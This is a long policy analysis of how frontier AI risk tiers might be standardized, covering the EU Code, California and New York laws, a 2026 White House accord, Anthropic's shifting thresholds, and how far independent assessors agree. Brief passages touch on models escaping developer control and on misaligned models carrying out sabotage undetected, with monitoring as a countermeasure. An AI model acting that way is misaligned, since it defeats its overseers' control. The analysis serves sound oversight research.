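GPT-6 Astra's Critical rating in cybersecurity very likely puts the model at Tier 3, the highest cyber tier. The Code requires at least one tier that the model hasn't reached, so OpenAI would have to add a Tier 4 describing a cyber capability beyond anything in its current scheme. In this way, law could extend a company's levels even though the regulator doesn't write them.

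#### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's framework fits the EU's list more closely. It has critical capability levels (CCLs) for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, and a tracked level for models that could undermine human control. But it has only one cyber level, so if a Gemini model reached it, Google DeepMind would need another, as OpenAI does because of Astra.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy couldn't meet the Code's requirements by itself, because it has no thresholds for cyberattacks or manipulation. To follow the Code, Anthropic would have to define them in a separate document, as OpenAI did for loss of control. A company could then have one set of levels for its own decisions and another for regulators, and a treaty would have to specify which set applied.

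Risk tiers written for regulators aren't necessarily strict. METR (2025) has published a template, based mainly on the Code, that any developer can adapt. The template includes a section on risk tiers, but METR warns that it doesn't believe the document is state of the art or reduces risks to acceptable levels.

### The Oxford proposal for standard tiers

The Oxford memo, published in June 2025, describes what a more standardized scale could look like. It came out of a meeting of experts from government, industry, academia and civil society, who wanted tiers that would let regulators compare companies and see how much each contributes to the total risk. They also wanted to leave companies room to develop better methods.

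Caputo and colleagues depart from current practice mainly by basing tiers on expected harm. A capability test can show that a model has the knowledge to make a weapon, but the risk also depends on who wants to use it, whether they can get past the safeguards, and what they would do next. Caputo and colleagues would estimate the likelihood and severity of each harm and place the result in a matrix. In their example, an 85 percent chance of a fairly insignificant harm and a 1 percent chance of a serious one might both be acceptable, but raising those chances to 95 and 5 percent might make both unacceptable.

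Estimates like these are uncertain, so the proposal adds a safety buffer matched to the likely error. If the limit for serious harm were 5 percent and an assessor estimated 4 percent, give or take two points, the model would go in the higher tier. Buffers would be larger in more dangerous tiers.

The memo recommends different methods depending on what assessors can measure:

- They would use numerical estimates where they have enough data.
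- Where they don't, they would describe representative disasters. The full disaster would mark the top tier and partial versions of it the lower ones.
- Where neither method works, they would fall back on capability levels.

Cybersecurity is the memo's best candidate for numerical estimates. Organizations already report attacks, and the experts expected AI to cause minor damage before major damage. Assessors could learn from the record of these incidents if capability rises slowly enough for one to build up. But OpenAI's models went from High with GPT-5.6 Sol to Critical with GPT-6 Astra, which may not have left much time.

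Loss of control is harder to express in numbers because the possible outcomes vary so widely. For risks whose severity is hard to quantify, *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) suggests describing the harmful scenario in words and setting a numerical limit on its probability. A government might, for instance, require the yearly chance of a model escaping its developer's control to stay below 1 in 10,000. The limit would be clear, but assessors might still estimate the probability very differently.

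Assessors would classify each system repeatedly, starting with a forecast before training and continuing after release. A model could move up a tier without changing if, for example, someone discovered a new way around its safeguards or a skilled terrorist group appeared. This makes sense for managing risk, but a shared scale would be harder to run because the parties would have to agree about the state of the world as well as the model. Caputo and colleagues suggest that governments supply some of this information, since they are better placed than companies to study malicious groups.

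#### What the experts left open

The memo leaves several design questions open, including who chooses the safeguards. A company could have a "risk budget" and pick any measures that bring a model down to an acceptable tier, weighing, for example, the price of a $500,000 technique against how much it reduces risk. Or a regulator could require particular safeguards at each tier regardless of cost. The first option encourages companies to find cheaper protections. The second may be safer while nobody can reliably measure how well safeguards work, or if regulators don't trust companies to balance cost against risk.

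The experts also thought that the tiers should eventually account for a model's benefits. They would leave benefits out for now because they saw no good way to compare a medical breakthrough with the expected deaths from an attack.

They also didn't agree on who should run the process, though they agreed that the current mix of companies, governments and outside evaluators was probably not the best one. The memo is therefore better evidence for standardizing tiers than for giving the job to any particular authority. It also doesn't propose cutoffs.

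### Standards bodies and the White House accord

Standards bodies could supply those details, and the new laws leave room for their standards. California's law requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards and industry best practices. The EU Code accepts that companies may be able to rely on international standards that cover the same topics.

The best-known existing standards don't contain a scale for ranking dangerous capabilities, though. OpenAI cites ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organization, and the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the American standards agency. Both concern how an organization should handle AI risks in general.

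A law that refers to best practice can also end up relying on the companies' own standards. The Code defines best practice as the methods that providers of the most advanced models accept as the best at a given time. If those providers haven't agreed on a capability threshold, a law that requires them to follow best practice won't provide one.

In the United States, the federal government has mostly asked companies to check themselves. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the agreement of September 29, 2026 was voluntary and covered internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms for companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The agreement fits the administration's stated preference for working with AI companies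 over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

Under the accord, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, with control standards and board reviews to follow in January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The reported terms don't include common capability levels. The January standards could still help if they specified how companies must elicit and document a model's abilities, because auditors would then check every company's evidence the same way. If the standards only required each company to follow its own framework, auditors could approve six different scales.

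The US government was also considering giving the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. That would bind the companies to their commitments, but it would not make their capability levels any more alike.

### What the law has settled so far

| Agreement on | EU Code | California and New York | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk domains | Four named risks | Three, without manipulation and with a narrower cyber category | None reported |
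| Thresholds | Each company defines its own tiers | Each company defines its own thresholds, with or without tiers | None reported |
| Evidence | Detailed reports to a regulator, but no common tests or baseline | Published summaries of assessments, but no common tests | Outside audits, with control standards due in January 2027 |
| Consequences | No release unless the company finds the risk acceptable; minimum security for model weights | Publishing a framework and reporting incidents | Internal controls and board reviews |

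Public authorities have made the most progress on risk domains and the least on thresholds. They have also agreed on some consequences, mainly duties to assess, publish and report. The main exception is the EU's security requirement, which doesn't depend on two companies placing a model at the same tier.

Supporters of a public scale can fairly say that these laws are only a first step. A company that must write down its tiers and send its evidence to a regulator gives that regulator the material for a common scale. The AI Office can compare full frameworks that the public sees only in summary. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the independent experts who led the drafting call the chapter a possible "starting point for global standards".

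But these laws don't require any regulator to take the next step. New York's financial regulator, which oversees the RAISE Act, has broad power to make rules, but it is unclear whether it could use that power to set thresholds that the Act leaves to developers.

### Do regulators know enough, and can they keep up?

There is some truth in the usual objection to a public scale, that regulators lack the expertise to write one. In 2025 the experts who led the drafting of the EU chapter said that the AI Office had hired excellent technical staff but needed many more. They wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people, and the whole team implementing the AI Act to 200. They added that nobody had the job of following developments at the frontier and working out what these meant for the Office.

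New York was even less prepared. Governor Hochul announced the first full-time hire for the state's AI oversight office in September 2026, little more than three months before the law was due to take effect (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The state attorney general set up a separate enforcement unit in November (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). California may find violations hard to detect. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement there will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

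Governments can recruit experts if they change how they hire. Britain's AI Security Institute approached researchers directly, paid well above normal government salaries and sped up its hiring, and it attracted staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Government institutes have also begun to test models together.

A regulator could set a threshold without running every test, because companies and outside evaluators could supply the evidence. The EU Code requires companies to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models on the market, in most cases including versions with the fewest safeguards. Governments also know more than companies do about nuclear weapons, which OpenAI can't fully study outside classified settings.

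A more serious worry is that governments may update their rules too slowly, especially rules based on computing power. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁵ operations. The drafting experts assumed the resulting duties would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, but they warned that hundreds of models might pass the limit within a few years, many of them well behind the frontier.

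Capability thresholds should stay valid longer than thresholds based on computing power, because helping a novice make a known biological weapon will be as dangerous in 2030 as it is now, however little computing power it takes. The tests will go out of date much sooner, so an authority could keep the threshold while a technical body updates the tests. The drafting experts recommended reviewing the EU chapter regularly, perhaps every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. Two years looks too long for tests, given how much models improved between 2025 and 2026.

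Companies don't always update their schemes at the right pace. OpenAI left its framework unchanged even after a model reached its Critical level, while Anthropic has revised its thresholds so often that others would struggle to build on its definitions.

Government is slow partly by political choice. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. Legislators removed that power to meet opponents' concerns. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology will recommend each year which models and developers to cover, but the legislature will have to pass any change.

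## The case against fixed levels

Anthropic, the first company to publish a safety framework, now doubts that anyone can write good capability levels far in advance. Its policy still has capability thresholds, but for future models the company no longer decides beforehand exactly which safeguards each threshold requires. It thinks a developer whose model crosses a threshold should make a strong argument that the remaining risk is low, and that someone else should judge the argument.

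Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) gives the fullest account of the reasons against fixed levels. Karnofsky worked with METR on the original idea for responsible scaling policies in 2023, wrote the Carnegie Endowment's paper on if-then commitments, and then led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy as an employee. He is defending a change that freed his employer from some burdensome promises, but he is also criticizing a design he once promoted.

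### Abilities don't improve in step

A single set of levels works best if dangerous abilities emerge together, and they may not. A model can be excellent at programming and still be poor at planning laboratory work. By March 2025 Anthropic had concluded that its thresholds didn't fall naturally into levels.

Anthropic's numbering had already become inconsistent. In its policy of that month, a weapons threshold called CBRN-3 and a research threshold called AI R&D-4 both required ASL-3 security, so a higher threshold number did not always mean stronger security. AI R&D-5 required at least ASL-4.

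This is a good objection to giving each model one overall level. It has little force against OpenAI's scheme, which rates each category separately, so GPT-6 Astra could be Critical in cybersecurity and below High in self-improvement.

### The gap between "safe" and "dangerous"

Anthropic's experience in biology is a bigger problem for fixed levels. When it announced its 2026 policy, Anthropic described preset levels as "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't establish that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such trials end.

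Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 as a precaution. More than nine months later, according to Karnofsky, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He concludes that a developer may become unable to show that its models are safe long before it can convince anyone else that they are dangerous. He had once imagined a single threshold that would come early enough to stop companies from imposing serious risks and late enough that governments would respond to a warning.

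A fixed level has to go somewhere in that gap. A level near the bottom makes developers pay for strong safeguards on models that may be harmless, while one near the top may lead them to act too late. The Carnegie Endowment paper favored acting early. Anthropic could afford to do that with ASL-3, but doing so at the next levels would have cost far more.

### Pressure to find that a model is below the line

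Anthropic's old policy implied that the company would need to protect model weights from theft by states once its models crossed the higher thresholds. Its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of this happening within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build the protection in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or slowing it almost as much as a pause would.

Admitting that a model had crossed one of these thresholds could therefore have badly damaged the company. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think this led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions, but an employee's admission that the rules were distorting his company's judgment is fairly strong evidence that the incentive was real.

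Preset safeguards can also draw effort away from more useful work. To meet ASL-3, Anthropic concentrated on a few security measures, especially limits on how fast data can leave its systems, which make large files such as model weights harder to steal. Karnofsky thinks this was a reasonable bet, but worries that it displaced many small, dull improvements. Some staff thought the standard required stopping even sophisticated employees with authorized access to the weights, while others thought it required much less.

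The old policy had one clear success, though. Karnofsky believes that without it, Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks, the tricks users employ to get around a model's refusals. That work required researchers, product teams, and the partners who sell access to the models to share a goal, which ASL-3 provided. He still thinks a specific list of safeguards makes sense where developers understand fairly well what should be on it, but he objects to writing such lists for abilities that nobody has yet had to contain.

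### Making a case for each model

Karnofsky's preferred alternative is inspired by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Developers would have some freedom in how they showed that risks were low, but they would have to address certain topics, and governments would enforce the system.

Anthropic's recommendations on misaligned AI illustrate how such a case might grow. At first, a developer might rely mainly on evidence that its models are too weak to carry out serious sabotage undetected. As the models improve, that becomes harder to believe, so the developer adds restrictions on what the models can reach, monitoring of what they do, and evidence that they don't tend to deceive people. It can strengthen the case gradually, without waiting for a new level.

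The approach also suits companies that use similar models differently. Suppose Alder keeps a powerful model in an isolated laboratory for twenty of its staff, while Birch sells the same model to millions of people. A list that required filters on customers' requests would not help Alder, which mainly faces theft and misuse by its own staff. Birch might need the filters and much more. If each company had to argue from its own circumstances, a reviewer could ask Alder about its employees and Birch about its customers.

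Anthropic's Risk Reports only have to describe the risk, whereas a safety case has to show that the risk is acceptable. Karnofsky thinks this makes honesty easier, because the company no longer needs a particular answer in order to continue. But it also means that Anthropic could report a high risk and continue anyway. An international agreement that required only Risk Reports would inform other countries of the risks but not protect them.

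### Redefining automated AI research

Anthropic changed the definition of its threshold for automated AI research four times between March 2025 and July 2026, which shows how hard it can be to say where a level begins.

| Version | What crosses the threshold | Problem the change addressed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1, March 2025 | Either of two thresholds: fully automating an entry-level researcher's job, or dramatically accelerating "effective scaling" | The earlier policy had not separated replacing junior staff from speeding up the whole field |
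| 3.0, February 2026 | A model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | "Dramatic" acceleration needed a number, and the entry-level test had become too subjective |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Replacing all of Anthropic's research staff at competitive cost, or doubling the pace of progress expected without AI's help | "Two years in one" could mean doubling progress or doubling researchers' productivity |
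| 3.4, July 2026 | As in 3.1, but the pace must also be double the fastest sustained pace seen without much help from AI | Anthropic had not said whether AI that merely kept progress from slowing would count |

In March 2025, Anthropic could rule out both research thresholds fairly simply, by showing that a model was unable to do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. By early 2026, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees instead.

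Version 3.0 of Anthropic's RSP replaced the entry-level and acceleration thresholds with a single one. The new wording used a number that Anthropic had previously used to interpret the higher threshold, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026). Anthropic no longer had to answer the awkward question of whether a model could do a junior researcher's whole job, or write up the misalignment risks of any model that crossed the entry-level threshold.

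Readers then pointed out that the new wording could refer to either researchers' productivity or the pace of progress, which don't necessarily double together. In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that it meant the pace of progress.

But version 3.1 also replaced version 3.0's baseline, the actual progress of 2018 to 2024, with the progress Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. Nobody can directly observe progress without that help once a company's researchers all use AI.

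Suppose models normally improve by 10 points a year on some measure of overall capability, and have never improved faster without AI's help. Then chips become so scarce that human researchers alone would manage only 4 points. With AI doing much of the research, models improve by 9. Under version 3.1, Anthropic might have had to say that it had crossed the threshold, because 9 is more than twice 4. Under version 3.4 it hasn't crossed it, because models would have to improve by 20 points to double the fastest past pace.

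Anthropic excluded this case because it wants the threshold to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, when better AI speeds up the development of still better AI. If AI only makes up for a shortage of chips, progress might continue at the same rate. The revision is sensible, but it partly restores the historical comparison that Anthropic had removed three months earlier.

The latest evidence doesn't show a clear step either. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI was making its own research significantly faster, but probably not twice as fast, and that it had not reached the threshold. According to a news story on Webull, the company was less confident of this than before because its most concrete tests were no longer registering improvements. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report, gives scores from a test of how well models could substitute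 for the company's researchers. Claude Mythos Preview scored 54.8 percent, the later Mythos 5 scored 50.3, and an unreleased model, Model 2, scored 62.8. It would be hard to say which of these scores, if any, should count as a new level.

### Who judges the argument?

Anthropic concedes that one party's view of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's." It therefore wants third parties to decide which developers must make a case and whether that case is good enough, and it wants countries to harmonize their standards of evidence. Anthropic has given up preset safeguards, but it would still need international agreement on what counts as a convincing argument.

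METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk from automating research. It agreed with the conclusion but thought the evidence in Anthropic's report was inadequate.

The staff survey was a large part of the problem. Anthropic had asked whether the model, with modest improvements to the software around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent, so someone who put the chance at 1 percent would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 49. Five of the 16 respondents initially gave a different answer. When Anthropic followed up, four of them put the chance below 50 percent, and the fifth never directly answered the question.

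METR also objected to the reasoning, because AI that can't completely replace researchers might still run all the experiments while people only choose the direction. That could speed up progress enormously.

METR was persuaded mostly by evidence from outside Anthropic's report, including METR's own tests and the months in which people had used the model without automating any dangerous field of research. A reviewer deciding whether to allow the release would not have had those months of experience. On the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic. Case-by-case arguments could therefore lead reviewers to different conclusions depending on when they looked, even if everyone agreed on how much risk was acceptable.

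Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and explained why. Williams and Freund, who work at GovAI, an AI policy research organization, accept this with some reluctance. They prefer it to keeping the promise and falling behind, or keeping it until the time came and then using an escape clause, which would have tempted Anthropic to understate the risk. But they also think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model whose risks are unacceptable, because admitting a high risk in a report and defending the release anyway would cause less alarm than breaking a promise.

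Critics also worry about self-assessment, because Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress. It must get an outside review only if its trust requests one, or if a model crosses the automated research threshold and the public report leaves out important information. The main automatic check on Anthropic's arguments therefore depends on a threshold that the company has found hard to define.

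Mowshowitz would prefer that companies honor a threshold even when they think a particular crossing shouldn't count. He accepts that they must sometimes relax their rules, but wants much better reasons for doing so, especially when a decision is pending. He expects that they will move a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless.

Anthropic's last revision took effect on July 8, 2026, a week before the cutoff date for the August report. The change probably didn't affect the finding, because if AI had not doubled the speed of the company's research, progress had probably not doubled under the version 3.1 test either. But outsiders can reach that view only because Anthropic published its estimate and the old wording.

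Mowshowitz also disagreed with OpenAI's decision in 2025 to drop its Low and Medium levels. He recognized that they had little practical effect, since OpenAI was willing to release Medium models anyway, but he thought they helped people compare models and see how close each was to being dangerous. OpenAI's ratings for self-improvement support his view. GPT-6 Astra was rated below High in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra was rated High in November, but the ratings did not show how far below High the earlier model had been. If levels carry few obligations, adding more of them adds little burden and gives outsiders more information.

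### What happened to biosafety levels

Anthropic borrowed the idea of safety levels from biology in 2023. The World Health Organization (WHO) had already moved away from fixed levels in the fourth edition of its *Laboratory Biosafety Manual*, published in 2020.

The previous edition of the WHO's laboratory biosafety manual described four biosafety levels for laboratories and four risk groups for germs. People often assumed that a germ in risk group 3 always needed a level 3 laboratory, though the WHO didn't intend the numbers to match automatically. In the 2020 edition, the WHO asks laboratories to start with the work they plan to do, estimate how likely an accident is and how bad it would be given the germ, the procedure and the skill of the staff, and then choose their precautions. Growing large amounts of a virus can call for stricter containment than testing a patient's sample for it.

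This supports Anthropic's view that safeguards shouldn't depend on the hazard alone. The risk from a model that is good at biology, like the risk from a dangerous germ, depends on who handles it and how.

Biosafety guidance doesn't support giving up steps altogether. The WHO manual still has three sets of measures: core requirements for all laboratories, heightened control measures where a risk assessment shows they are needed, and maximum containment for the most dangerous work. The main American biosafety manual kept all four biosafety levels in its 2020 edition.

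The WHO is also strictest where the danger is greatest, whereas Anthropic is more specific about its existing ASL-3 protections than about future models. Biologists can write detailed rules for the worst known germs because they have decades of experience handling them and records of past infections. AI developers have no such experience with models far more capable than today's. The precedent suggests that detailed rules may return as experience grows, and that reviewers will need a common method in the meantime.

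### Levels without preset safeguards

Most of Karnofsky's argument concerns what happens after a model reaches a level. In his view, Anthropic's old table was meant to serve three purposes: to recommend what would make AI safe worldwide, to organize public assessments of risk, and to push the company to build safeguards quickly. A common scale could organize public risk assessments without prescribing every safeguard. A level would then determine when a developer had to present a safety case, who would review it and how much evidence it had to contain.

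Google DeepMind's critical capability levels (CCLs) already trigger safety cases. The FDA similarly sorts medical devices into three classes that help determine how much evidence a manufacturer must provide. Anthropic (2026) proposed in June that a law should cover developers based on their computing power and their revenue or research spending, but said a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later.

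A scale like this would reduce the pressure Karnofsky describes, because admitting that a model had reached a level would lead to a review rather than an automatic pause. It would not make the levels easier to define. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research in April and July 2026, after it had stopped attaching fixed lists of safeguards to future thresholds.

The parties could partly avoid this problem by treating a model as having reached a level once its developer can no longer show that it hasn't. Anthropic did this with ASL-3 in 2025, and OpenAI took a similar approach when it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. This would subject some harmless models to review, which is tolerable if the review is reasonably quick.

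The argument against fixed levels therefore rules out a scale that specifies every safeguard years in advance, but not one that sets when developers must make their case. Such a scale could include some preset safeguards. Developers already know a good deal about keeping novices from using a model to make known biological weapons, so a shared minimum set of safeguards seems practical there. A fixed list would be much harder to justify for automated AI research, where Anthropic is still working out what the threshold means.

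## Whether different assessors would give a model the same level

Somebody has to decide whether a model has reached a level, even if reaching it only means that the developer must make its case. A shared definition is of little use if two competent assessors apply it to the same model and disagree. No published study seems to have had several teams independently place one model on one scale, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from controlled trials, joint exercises by government institutes, and cases where a developer and an outsider examined the same model.

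### From a threshold's wording to a rating

Suppose a model reaches a threshold if it gives novices significant help with making a known biological weapon. An assessor has to take several steps to turn that definition into a rating, and has some discretion at every step.

The assessor starts with a threat model, which describes who might attack, how they would do it and what currently stops them. If one assessor thinks the hardest part for a novice is growing a virus and another thinks it's obtaining the materials, they will test the AI model for different skills.

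Next, the assessor chooses proxy tests, harmless tasks that stand in for the dangerous ones. The Frontier Model Forum describes three common approaches: comparing the model with an older one already judged safe, testing for a skill that most attackers lack, and simulating a large part of the attack. Simulations usually provide the strongest evidence, but they are slow and expensive, so an assessor with little time may use a quiz instead.

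Assessors also make choices about how to elicit a model's capabilities, including which tools it gets, how many attempts it may make and whether to use a version trained not to refuse. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its recent tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several answers. It thought it was unlikely to have underestimated its models by much, but another assessor using those techniques might well have recorded higher scores.

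Experts then have to interpret the scores. They often compare them with human experts' performance and conclude that the danger is low if a novice using the model still performs well below an expert. This assumes that only near-expert skill is dangerous. An assessor who worries about moderately skilled attackers would set a lower threshold.

Finally, someone decides whether to assign the level, order more tests or accept the remaining doubt.

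### Two biology trials with opposite results

The choice of test can determine the finding. For example, one trial in a real laboratory found no uplift on its main outcome, while another, done at a computer, found a large uplift. The two trials also differed in many ways besides the setting.

Zhang and colleagues recruited two groups for the computer trial. Ten people with backgrounds such as English or philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. Another 47, who had studied science or engineering and could program in Python, did longer coding tasks, typically one each. All 57 counted as biology novices, so assessors using a common scale that specified only "novice" could recruit either group.

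Participants in both arms of the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The researchers suggest that people may learn skills such as keeping samples sterile better by watching than by reading. They also point out that the usual biology tests are technical questions written by experts, yet people often treat a model's score on them as a prediction of how much the model would help a novice.

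Assessors could interpret the laboratory result itself differently because so few people succeeded, only 4 of 77 with AI and 5 of 76 without. A rough calculation from these numbers gives a 95 percent confidence interval for AI's effect on the success rate from about nine percentage points worse to six points better. If the threshold were a gain of five points, one assessor could correctly report that the trial found no uplift, and another could correctly report that it hadn't ruled out a gain that large.

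A larger trial would narrow the range, but researchers would need roughly 500 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a five-point gain from the same starting rate. That is nearly seven times as many as took part in this trial, which was already the largest of its kind.

### One model, several results

Cyber tests are quicker and cheaper to repeat, but assessors still got different results for Claude Mythos Preview. Britain's AI Security Institute reports in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model completed the simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. Anterola and colleagues give its success rate on the same network as 6 in 10.

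The likely explanation is that there were two versions of the model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June review of the public evidence, distinguishes an early internal version from the much stronger one that Anthropic gave to selected organizations in April. The institute later tested the April version, which also completed a second simulated network that the model had failed to complete in the first round. Luck may also have contributed, since there were only ten attempts each time.

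The early version was about as good at hacking as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so skeptics who had that version in mind were right to see no great advance. A rating attached only to the name "Mythos Preview" would have left it unclear which version was rated.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber tests, most of which measure how well a model can exploit a known flaw. It estimated that the April version was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. It put GPT-5.5 about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. Both models scored near the maximum on many of the tests first used to compare them, so the difference became clear only on newer, harder tests.

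Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos Preview was better at finding unknown flaws. Serious flaws recorded across 21 organizations were 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, which is heavily audited, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. An assessor who gave most weight to exploiting flaws would therefore see a large advance, but one who gave most weight to finding them might not.

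The tests that Epoch AI combined also use different scoring rules. Britain's institute averages the results of single attempts. Anthropic, in a test on financial software, gives a model eight attempts at each task, and OpenAI counts a simulated network as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds. A model with a 10 percent chance of success on each independent attempt would score 10 percent under the British rule. If one success were enough, it would score 57 percent with eight attempts (1 − 0.9⁸) and 81 percent with 16.

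### When the tests run out

Saturation is a growing problem for placing models at a level. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes skilled humans when the model completes such tasks half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If one level began at 8 hours and the next at 40, this interval would be compatible with the model being below both thresholds, between them or above both.

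Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the test set has few very long tasks, and that METR has often had to guess how long people would take on them. The results also depend more on the analysis as models approach the top of the scale. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model, its estimates of recent models' time horizons fell by up to 20 percent, and its estimates for earlier models changed less.

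*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) suggests that assessors could agree on how fast models are improving but disagree on how capable any one model is. The doubling time for horizons changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis. But if the estimates of human working time were off by as much as individual people differ, the horizons would be 2.3 times longer or shorter. Horizons now double about every 3.6 months, so an error of that size equals a little over four months of progress. Two assessors could differ by that much on when models crossed a fixed threshold, or by more if they erred in opposite directions.

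METR has since added harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results, and its full title adds that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Most of the figures for how long the new tasks take humans are still estimates, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). Some of the tasks also call for judgment, so no program can check the answers. For example, METR asked models to design tests that it could use in its own research, and its staff graded them. The staff found none good enough to use, although they placed Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar".

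Using human graders reintroduces the disagreement that automatic scoring was supposed to remove. METR has few tasks that need human graders, and its researcher Matt Putz calls them "much harder to study, and especially to quantify." These tasks matter a great deal for the thresholds on automated AI research, because choosing a promising direction is a large part of a researcher's job.

The gap between performance on tests and on real work can be very large. Faisal reports that the writer Ramez Naam calculated time horizons on real work from internal data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published. At an 80 percent success rate, the horizons were about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. Extrapolating from METR's chart gave figures 41 and 33 times higher. These results depend on Naam's adjustments, but even a much smaller gap could move a model by a level.

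### Levels assigned because nobody can rule them out

Tests can more easily show that a model is below a threshold than that it has reached it. Suppose a novice would need a model's help with planning an attack, obtaining materials, growing a virus and releasing it. A model that is useless at any one of these can't get the novice through the whole process. Good results on tests of all four would remove the reasons for thinking that the model is safe, but the novice might still fail in a real laboratory, as most participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues did.

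A model's failure on a test is reassuring only if the assessor tried hard enough to elicit the ability and tested for something attackers need. An attacker might also combine two models, using each where the other is weak.

When tests can no longer rule out a level, developers sometimes act as if the model has reached it, as Anthropic did with ASL-3 and OpenAI did with Astra. This is sensible when the harm could be catastrophic, because an attack could happen before the developer has proof.

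But assessors then have to decide how much doubt is enough to assign the higher level, and thresholds rarely specify this. Suppose Alder and Birch, the invented companies from earlier, have the same evidence and both put the chance that a model has reached a threshold at 10 percent. Each weighs the harm of missing a dangerous model against the harm of needlessly restricting a harmless one. If a miss is *L* times as harmful as a needless restriction, it makes sense to assign the level when the chance is above 1/(1 + *L*).

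Alder thinks missing the higher level would be 20 times as bad as assigning it wrongly, so it assigns that level whenever the chance that the model has reached it is above 1/21, or about 5 percent. Birch thinks a miss would be three times as bad, so it waits until the chance is above 25 percent. They agree on the chance, but it falls between their thresholds, so Alder publishes the higher level and Birch the lower one. More testing could resolve this only if it moved their shared estimate below 5 percent or above 25 percent.

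A rating given as a precaution looks the same as one based on demonstrated capability. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity after watching it break into hardened software, but rated it High in biology as a precaution. Ratings would be easier to compare if each developer stated whether it had shown that the model reached the level or only that it could not rule this out.

### How much disagreement comes from luck

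Two assessors can disagree by chance even if they make all the same choices. Suppose each gives a model 50 independent tasks of the same difficulty and assigns the level if the model succeeds on at least 30 (60 percent). If *q* is the chance that one assessor assigns the level, they agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)².

| Model's true success rate | Chance that one assessor assigns the level | Chance that the two agree |
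|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 51% |
| 65% | 81% | 70% |
| 70% | 95% | 91% |
| 80% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

For a model whose true rate is exactly at the pass mark of 60 percent, the assessors agree only about half the time. At ten points above the mark, they agree about nine times in ten. For models between these two rates, using more tasks increases agreement. With 200 tasks each, agreement on a model with a true rate of 65 percent would rise from 70 to about 89 percent. But agreement at exactly 60 percent would stay close to half however many tasks they used.

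Using more tasks can make assessors agree less often if they elicit the model differently. Suppose one gives the model good tools and it succeeds 70 percent of the time, while the other gives it poor tools and it succeeds 55 percent of the time. They assign the same level about 31 percent of the time with 50 tasks each, but about 9 percent of the time with 200 tasks each, because more tasks bring each assessor's result closer to the success rate its own tools produce.

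### What government institutes learned by testing together

Government institutes have tried to find out how such differences arise. Nine countries and the European Union belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. Its members had run three joint testing exercises by July 2025.

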